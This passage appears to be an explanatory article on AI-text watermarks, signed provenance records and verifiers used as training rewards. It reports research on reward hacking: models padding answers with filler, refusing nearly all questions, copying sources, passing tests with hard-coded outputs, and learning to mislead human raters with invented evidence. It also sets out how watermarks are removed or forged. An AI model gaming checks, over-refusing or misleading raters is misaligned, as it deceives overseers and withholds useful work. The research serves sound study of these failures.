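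Better models could overturn the findings about quality more easily than the other findings. GPT-4o is now old, and Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote that cheap reasoning models or specialized reward functions might make a judge accurate enough for the attack. At the same removal rate, a perfect judge would raise the success rate after human review from 10% to 26%, if it blocked only harmful changes and left enough harmless ones. Speed was another obstacle in 2025, when one method took 213 seconds per step, but faster models would reduce that time.

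It is less clear that better models would make the altered texts untraceable. They could make larger changes without damaging a text, which would help move it further from the original. But Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that there may be no way to turn one good answer into another gradually without passing through bad ones. Gradually turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* would produce some muddled hybrids. A better judge of quality would reject those more reliably, which could make the attack harder.

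OpenAI's 2026 figures for textGrain show how detection falls as the share of replaced words grows. This tests a weak watermark, whereas the theorem concerns an attacker who may change anything as long as the result is equally good, so the figures don't settle the matter. They do suggest that a current watermark can lose most of its signal well before a text becomes unrecognizable.

### Proving a stated origin

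The theorem assumes that somebody wants to remove the evidence. But people often want to prove where something came from. A news agency wants readers to know that a photograph is its own, and a company wants customers to recognize its announcements. In these cases, a signed record can show whether the stated origin is genuine.

The main standard for signed records of origin is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signer computes a short fingerprint of the content, then uses a private key to sign the fingerprint and the attached information. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing the content changes its fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. Producing a new signature in the signer's name requires the private key.

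According to OpenAI, a signed record of origin can include where the content came from, how somebody created or edited it, and who signed that information. Anthropic notes that makers of cameras and photo-editing software use the same standard. Claude attaches a signed record to supported image files, and Anthropic offers a free tool for checking it.

A signed record of origin is easy to lose because it is attached to the file and is not part of the picture itself. OpenAI says the record can be lost when, for example, someone uploads the file, changes its format, resizes it or takes a screenshot, so the company combines C2PA records with SynthID watermarks for images and audio. Text copied from a chat window usually has no file to carry a record, which is one reason companies watermark the words.

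A valid signature is therefore much stronger evidence about an image's origin than a missing one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images come from a model that signs everything, and that 60% of those lose their signature as people share them. A checker finds 120 valid signatures, all on images from the model. Of the 880 unsigned images, 180 come from the model, so an unsigned image has a 20% chance of coming from it, compared with 30% for an image picked at random. If 95% of the signatures are lost, the chance for an unsigned image is 29%, so a missing signature provides almost no evidence.

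Optimization affects a signature differently depending on what the signature is for. Someone who wants to deceive can discard a signature that reveals an image is AI-made, but would have to forge one that shows a photograph came from a respected agency, which is extremely difficult without the agency's private key. The Iranian operation that invented seven journalists could easily have removed a mark of AI origin from its articles, but it couldn't have signed them as the work of a real newspaper.

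Signed records of origin can keep a provenance monitor informative under optimization pressure, but only if the checker demands proof of a stated origin and treats everything else as unproven. This works for a news agency's photographs because the agency can sign all of them. It works badly for student essays because an honest student has no comparable signature to show, and a student could sign a chatbot's essay anyway.

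### Forged watermarks

Watermarks generally give weaker proof of origin than signatures do. A watermark's calculated false positive rate covers only text written without regard to the key, so it excludes human writing that someone has deliberately made to look marked, perhaps to get an honest writer accused or to blame a company for something its model didn't write. The European Commission (2026) counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of the reliability of a method for marking AI text.

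A forger can start by editing real model output. Suppose the 200-token text with 130 green tokens contains safety advice, and somebody reverses it by inserting a "not". The insertion adds one token and may recolor the next, so the z-score stays around 4. The detection result is correct because the model wrote most of the text, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the dangerous advice also came from the model.

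A watermark that survives small edits also survives small malicious ones. A signature that fails after any change would detect those edits, but an innocent correction would also invalidate it. A single mark can't both survive edits and reveal every change, so a company could use a robust watermark to show that its model was involved and a fragile signature to show that nobody has altered the text since.

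The key that detects an ordinary secret-key watermark can also help create one, so the company can't publish that key as it would a public key. Even a detector's answers can reveal something about the hidden pattern. *VOW* (2026) reviews earlier research in which detector scores helped people remove and forge marks. One defense is for the detection service to look for suspicious series of related queries, but it can't do this if it protects users' privacy by never seeing the texts they submit, as the VOW system does.

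Anthropic and OpenAI currently restrict their text detectors to approved organizations. Rijo reports that OpenAI cited the risk of missed marks and false positives. The restriction should also make forgery harder, but it prevents most teachers and editors, who might have the most use for a detector, from checking a text themselves.

Some researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of evidence by hiding a cryptographic signature in the words. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme in which the program keeps drawing possible continuations until it finds ones that encode the signature. Anyone can verify the text with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can sign new text. Such a mark is hard to forge, but the theorem still applies, so an attacker with both oracles can remove it.

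### Models without a mark

All of these text watermarks are added by the program that draws the tokens. For ChatGPT and Claude, that program runs on a company's servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it runs on the user's own computer, so the user decides whether to add a watermark. Google has released SynthID-Text as open source, which lets operators of such models use it, but Google can't force them to.

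Open-weight models also let people avoid watermarks without the removal attack in the impossibility theorem. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't write anything as good as the marked text and so has to start from it. Someone with an unmarked model of the same quality can ask it for a new essay instead. As open-weight models improve, fewer users will have a reason to remove a watermark, however hard it is to remove.

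A text without a mark may come from an unmarked model, or from a marked one after heavy editing. Anthropic adds that the text may be too short, or may come from a model that didn't yet have a watermark. Each company's detector recognizes only its own mark, so a text in which Anthropic's detector finds no mark could still have been written by ChatGPT.

A detected mark is more informative, but it doesn't establish authorship. Anthropic explains that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude translates a person's writing, the translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word. Text that Claude only proofread usually contains too few of its choices for the mark to be detected. A teacher who permits translation software but forbids ghostwriting therefore can't tell from a mark alone whether a student broke the rules.

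### Real signatures on false content

A signature protects a statement about origin, but the content can be false even if that statement is true. A camera could attach a valid signature to a photograph of a computer screen showing an invented scene. If *Die Aktuelle* had signed its fake interview with Michael Schumacher, the signature would have correctly identified the magazine as the source.

Knowing the source of a claim can help readers judge how far to trust it, and tells them whom to hold responsible. But trust in a source is only a prediction about its accuracy. The AP could have put a valid signature on its mistaken report on Netflix, because it did publish that report.

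## Fact-checkers as optimization targets

An automatic fact-checker would compare the claims in the AP's Netflix report with other sources and ignore any signature on the report. Developers have begun to use such checkers as verifiers in training, rewarding a model when its claims pass the check. The model's score can rise because it makes fewer false claims, but also because it pads its answers, shortens them or declines to answer.

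### From a response to a score

Most automatic fact-checkers follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short claims that each make sense on their own.
2. A program searches the web or a reference collection for passages about each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. The program counts the supported claims.

The sentence "Netflix, which has just split its shares, is down 71% this year" would become two claims, and a good checker would find support only for the claim about the share split.

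FActScore (2023) checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and checks them by searching the web. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore's designers objected to SAFE's relevance check because it also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore gives credit for a supported claim whether or not it answers the question.

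If a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

- precision = S/T
- recall = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In F1@K, K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. If a response makes 10 claims and 6 are supported, its precision is 0.6. With K set to 20, its recall is 0.3 and its F1@20 is 0.4. Nobody knows how many facts an ideal answer would contain, so researchers often set K to the median number of claims made by a group of models. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could change the F1@K of the same responses by more than 0.1.

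### Raising the score without correcting anything

Suppose a developer rewards a model with S/(1 + T), which is nearly the same as precision but avoids dividing by zero. The table shows the reward a model could get by changing a response that makes 6 supported claims and 4 false ones.

| Change to the response | Supported | False | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Add 10 trivial true claims | 16 | 4 | 0.76 |
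| Keep only the 2 safest claims | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Delete the false claims | 6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Correct the false claims | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the errors raises the score the most, but it requires knowing which claims are false and what the truth is. Adding filler requires no such knowledge, and 24 trivial claims would raise the score as much as deleting all four errors. Cutting the response to two safe claims also scores higher than leaving it unchanged, although the reader loses four true claims.

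Declining scores zero under this formula, but some other rewards give points for it to encourage a model to admit ignorance. KnowRL, a training method for short questions, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs with this reward, the model ended up declining 97–100% of questions. In a fifth run, which started with supervised training and used a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

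Refusals can also inflate a published score. KnowRL's released model raised accuracy on 500 short questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, but these figures exclude the questions it declined. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Researchers at Meta ran into the filler problem early. They asked a model in training, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in 2025, therefore proposed a reward with three parts:

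S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × relevance.

The middle term rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. The researchers also had to cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds before they could use it during training.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

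| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

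The model that Xilun Chen and colleagues present as their main result uses precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims.

Rewarding precision and detail but not relevance produced the best factuality scores and the worst answers. The researchers found that these answers contained general statements that were true but irrelevant. Filler can't explain the whole improvement, because unsupported claims fell by about half in most versions. The main model made 29 supported claims per answer. If it had still made 22 unsupported ones, it would have needed about 47 supported claims to reach the same precision. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final score, though in different implementations, and no human checked the facts.

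### A test of five methods on the same benchmark

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including Meta's and KnowRL, and compared the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts for long answers. Overall, no method significantly beat the original model.

They note two exceptions, both on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. A method called FAITH had higher precision, but only because it usually answered in one word, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Meta's method raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when they increased K to 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and Meta's method lost 18.

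The retrained Meta model included true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. In an earlier run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It admitted ignorance and described what garden designers do in general. This response scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. When restored, the relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, less than the 0.22 added by the ten trivial claims in the worked example.

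VeriScore overrates answers like these. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. But the untrained model also lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on the other prompts, and 36% was the lowest share of biographies with filler among those methods. So the filler figures show a weakness in the metric without establishing that training on Meta's reward made filler more common. The filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand and agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

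The comparison is also a weak test of Meta's method, because the model received about a tenth of the published training (400 steps instead of roughly 3,700). Amatya and colleagues adjusted a small set of added parameters, while Meta trained the whole model. In the original setup, their version gained 1.1 points of precision on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains of about 20 points. They trained each method only once.

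### Giving no credit to a response with any error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores each response as a whole. A language model compares the response with retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. If a response makes four false claims and the pages contradict at least one of them, it gets 0 whether it makes 10 claims in total or 20, so adding filler doesn't raise its score.

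Shorter answers become more attractive, though. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a response with ten claims has a 35% chance of containing no errors, and a response with three has a 73% chance. The researchers relied on a KL penalty to keep answers informative. In one comparison, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to short, empty answers, and tripling the weight prevented this.

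With Qwen3-8B, another small open model, the binary reward cut the share of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training the same model on VeriScore cut the share to 40.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers for general quality, from 54.7 to 42.2. The binary reward left that score at 53.9. The drop to 40.6% suggests that training on VeriScore can remove many errors, which Amatya and colleagues couldn't establish from their short run of Meta's method.

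Most of the improvement from the binary reward came from the model leaving things out. With training, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Tong Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same before and after training, so the model had become better at withholding guesses without learning new facts.

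The binary checker also has a loophole, because it is told to pass any statement that the evidence doesn't contradict. A made-up claim about an obscure politician's childhood pet would pass. The researchers' final test counted unsupported claims as errors, and those fell sharply, so the model doesn't seem to have switched to uncheckable inventions on a large scale, though it still could with more training.

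### Copying, coverage and central claims

Some assistants answer from passages that a search engine supplies, and the checker only decides whether those passages support each sentence, so a copied sentence is the most likely to pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of supported sentences and tried two common defenses. An "empty" sentence, such as "The song was released," is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone. The last column shows how often the expected answers appeared in the text.

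| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

In every case, the reward rose and the answers became less useful. Penalizing copying led to a model that refused most questions.

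Pham and colleagues instead give credit only to supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add something beyond the question. They also compare sentences with one another during training, so that a copied sentence gains nothing from being part of a good answer. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. Despite this gain in reliability, two AI judges rated the answers about as good as the original model's.

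Another way to discourage short answers is to specify what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models list the key points for each question. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for fully supported answers, meaning those with no unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the key points fell from 46% to 33%. Rewarding only coverage raised it to 55% but cut the share of fully supported answers to 10%. With a weighted mix of the two rewards and a small bonus for relevance, 27% of answers were fully supported and coverage was 50%. Both figures are higher than the original model's but lower than when the model was trained on that goal alone.

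The Chinese company Baichuan addressed filler in a medical model by grouping repeated claims and giving more weight to those central to the answer. Its system also withholds the penalty for errors until an answer scores well on medical content, so that the model doesn't learn to say as little as possible. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, report a hallucination rate of about 3.5%, compared with 8% when they trained without the factual penalty. Medical quality, measured on the HealthBench test, was slightly lower with the penalty (about 0.665 instead of 0.68). To save time, the system reuses old verdicts for claims that look similar. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this can confuse claims with slightly different drug doses, so a wrong dose could receive the verdict given to the right one.

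The checker's own mistakes are a separate problem. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeats each check after removing the most relevant sentence of evidence. If the verdict hardly changes, the checker was probably not relying on that evidence, and the verdict gets less weight in training. This adjustment helped slightly: a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 25.4 over four hallucination tests with it and 24.4 without it.

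### Repair, concealment or a worse answer

Precision alone can't distinguish these outcomes, but the numbers of supported and unsupported claims often can. The rows below come from different prompts and checkers, so only the change within each row is meaningful. FactAlign, one of the five methods Amatya and colleagues tested, trains a model on answers labeled good or bad according to their SAFE scores.

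| Case | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filler only (the worked example) | 6 → 16 | 4 → 4 |
| Meta's method as published | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Meta's method with a tenth of the training, biographies | 12.0 → 10.1 | 15.6 → 15.3 |
| Binary reward, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| FactAlign's released model | 30.5 → 32.4 | 14.7 → 12.0 |
| FAITH, biographies | 12.0 → 0.4 | 15.6 → 0.2 |

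Adding filler conceals errors, because it lowers the share of false claims without removing any. None of the trained models shows that pattern by itself. The binary reward led mainly to repair by deletion, since the false claims disappeared and nearly all the true ones remained. FactAlign's released model also appears to show repair, on a smaller scale, and SAFE's relevance check makes filler a less likely explanation for the model's extra supported claims. FAITH's one-word biographies are degraded output, because they contain almost no errors but are useless as biographies.

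Meta's published result probably reflects a mixture of real corrections and vaguer statements. Unsupported claims fell by half, which adding filler can't achieve, and the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. But a model can also reduce the number of unsupported claims by replacing a risky statement with a vague one, such as "Netflix shares have moved this year". Tong Chen and colleagues found that the model they trained on VeriScore tended to write in generalities. Such a change would look like a correction in the counts, so somebody still has to read the answers or test them for the facts a reader needs.

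### What retrieved evidence leaves out

A checker that requires supporting evidence treats a true claim like a false one if its search results don't support it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the untrained model's biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell from 35% to 14%, although the text hadn't changed. VeriScore also rejects claims that its evidence does support. Among the hand-labeled claims on which both annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

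These mistakes are more likely for obscure people and for facts that few websites repeat, so training against such a checker encourages a model to stick to well-documented facts, even when it could correctly state more obscure ones. The binary checker avoids penalizing obscure facts, but the same rule makes it accept inventions on subjects that nobody has written about.

Sources can also be wrong. A checker that searched the web on the evening of July 15, 2015 might have found the AP's own report and counted it as support for the claim that Netflix shares had fallen 71%. Pages that repeated the mistake would have looked like further confirmation. Training against this checker would teach a model to agree with the checker's sources, even when they are wrong.

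Even with perfect sources, checking claims one at a time can miss a misleading answer. "A Netflix share costs 71% less than it did in January" was true after Netflix's stock split, and the price record would support it. But a reader who didn't know about the split would conclude that investors had lost most of their money. To catch this, a checker would have to look for what the answer left out. Price records also can't show whether the writer knew about the split, which is what a lie detector would try to determine.

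## Tests, rubrics and proofs as optimization targets

A fact-checker depends on the sources it finds, but a computer can check a proof or run a program without outside sources. Proof checkers come closest to an ideal defect monitor, followed by software tests, language models scoring with a rubric, and human raters. Each misses a different kind of error.

### Proof checkers

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. Unless the software has a bug, a model can't get an invalid proof accepted, even with a million attempts. This mattered in 2026, when AI systems began solving famous open problems. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026)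 recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The theorem is that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means this, as with the misstated claim about sums of two primes. For example, if the statement mistakenly limited the methods to n steps for an n-by-n grid, it would be true but trivial, because the permanent depends on all n² entries and combining them takes at least n² − 1 steps.

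Experts can read the statement of a famous theorem, which is usually far shorter than its proof. Nobody gives the same care to the thousands of formal problems that developers use to train and test models. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that had no content or were impossible to prove. They also cite a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

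The software around a proof checker can fail too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a benchmark task that accepted a Lean proof after a custom command had switched off Lean's central check.

### Software tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Code that works only on the tested inputs will pass. Rajan found one program that was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests.

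SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each bug, and the patch counts as a fix if it passes the project's tests. Rajan studied 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The November version of the study reports that 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. Several papers, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, report 28.5%, a figure from the first version, released in June 2026, which counted 14 tasks. The November version excludes three of those because their only passing patches were the correct fix.

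Even the corrected figure depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. Rajan compared each passing patch with the project's own fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch can behave differently from that fix and still be acceptable, so the last column below counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Different on an input from the bug report |
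|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the official fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the official fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to the position of a model in training, which doesn't see the official fix. But these attackers had instructions to cheat. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed that only 12 (0.9%) were wrong. That is a lower bound, since a patch counted only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three reviews by AI models agreed that it was wrong. A separate audit, TestJack, used different models and rules and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. These estimates are so far apart that the true rate is still unknown.

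Wrong patches also get into training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on test-passing patches from earlier runs. An AI review of 873 of these patches that differed from the official fix judged 6.9% to be wrong. In Rajan's study, 62% of the additional tests that a model wrote failed on the official fix, so using them to filter out wrong patches would also have penalized correct work.

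### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how weak tests affect a model trained on them. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the copy trained on the stricter tests did only 0.2 points better. The statistical analysis put that gap at no more than 0.75 points.

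The original tests still rewarded a lot of wrong code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training didn't teach the model to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Weak checks can do far more harm when one trick works on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In Zhang's study, each task's tests accepted wrong programs specific to that task, so the model probably had no general trick to learn. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps. A more capable model might learn to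 recognize weak tests and write code just to pass them.

### Rubrics scored by a model

Many tasks have no test to run. For medical questions, a developer can instead write a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model mark each item as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the items met, divided by the total weight of the rubric. Wrong answers can pass if the model marks too generously. For example, if an item requires a drug's name and its maximum dose, the model might give credit for the name alone.

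Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others, then had three frontier models regrade the answers. The table's "disputed credits" are rubric items that the training judge newly marked as met but all three frontier models marked as not met. Judges also compared the overall quality of the trained and original models' answers on a seven-point scale, without seeing the rubric.

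| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the three models, science | 76% | 92% |
| Disputed credits, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Disputed credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

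With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the three models' score had leveled off. Results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Moya and colleagues suggest that such errors can multiply because wrong answers have more influence on the next update as they become a larger share of the accepted ones.

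The strong judge produced about a seventh as many disputed credits, but they were of the same kinds. Of all disputed credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of an item, 35% to answers that hadn't stated what the judge credited, and 29% to answers that were merely close to the point. Model judges can also fail completely. Gupta and Joshi describe one that gave credit for stock opening phrases. After a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

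A careful judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

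About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and only 9% to avoiding faults or getting facts right. Adding material could therefore raise the score even if some of it was wrong, much as filler raises some factuality rewards. However, the evidence that quality was lower came from other AI models, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

They also found a warning sign that doesn't require other judges. They had the model in training answer questions with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three frontier models' score. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that a training record can't reveal accepted errors in general,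 because the warning sign draws on the model's own understanding of the rubric. It probably works only where that understanding is better than the judge's.

Another option is to give the model judge less to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that manage email, calendars and similar apps. Its verifier requires an exact match for details such as ID numbers and uses a model judge with rubrics only for free text. On 450 human-labeled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a model judge alone.

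### Human raters

People can notice faults that no rubric lists, but they have limited time and knowledge. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with the standard method of rewarding answers that people are likely to approve. They then gave human raters 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training hadn't made the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

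Some of the wrong answers cited selective or invented evidence, and some of the faulty programs had become harder to read. The models are now old, but raters still have to judge work they don't have time to check fully.

### An experiment with an exact reward

The studies of tests and rubrics measured true quality with another set of tests or a group of models, which could also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task narrow enough for a computer to score every answer exactly.

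The task is to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. The policy uses ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all and work out which features matter. If a request stays blocked no matter how seven of the features change, the other three are enough to explain the decision.

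The exact reward is mainly an F1 score for the features an explanation cites. If three features determine the decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.55.

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, against each for 150 steps, recording the exact score of every answer. They measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two answers. When the verifier ties them, that counts as half an error. If a verifier ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 10 wrongly and ties on 20, its selection error is (10 + 10)/100, or 0.20. A perfect verifier scores 0, and coin flipping scores 0.5.

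True quality was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two separate runs.

| What the verifier does | Selection error | Average overrating | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
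| Checks only the decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

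Training on the exact reward raised true quality to an average of 0.87, but training on the verifier in the second row lowered it. Citing more features can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The explanations contained slightly fewer words, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

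A verifier that misread 15% of features at random led to about the same final quality as the over-generous verifier. But its scores ended at 0.52 and 0.35, below the true quality, so a developer would have had reason to worry, whereas the over-generous verifier's score of 0.94 would have looked like success.

The two verifiers also did their damage differently. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and favors those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that step. This happened in about 40% of steps with the over-generous verifier in the second row, and never with random errors. The over-generous verifier therefore did a similar amount of damage in fewer updates. The researchers summarized the pattern as

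damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that changed the model,

where damage is the final quality lost compared with training on the exact reward. β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. For the run that ended at 0.67, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. The researchers fitted the formula to these same runs, so the close match isn't an independent test.

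Checking only the decision stopped learning almost entirely. The prompt already stated whether the policy had allowed or blocked the request, so nearly every explanation repeated the decision correctly and earned the full reward. With no differences in reward to learn from, the model didn't change in 137 of the 150 steps. The same would happen with math problems that a model always answers correctly, even if its reasoning is poor.

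Some inaccurate verifiers did little harm because they still ranked answers well. The verifier with an outdated policy gave scores more than 0.3 too low by the end, yet models trained with it were about as good as those trained on the exact reward. The language-model judge also worked well, although the researchers tested only one judge in a single run.

They recommend measuring selection error before training and choosing a strict verifier over a generous one if neither is exact. That preference may not hold for random errors. They cite a study of school math problems in which rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting incorrect ones.

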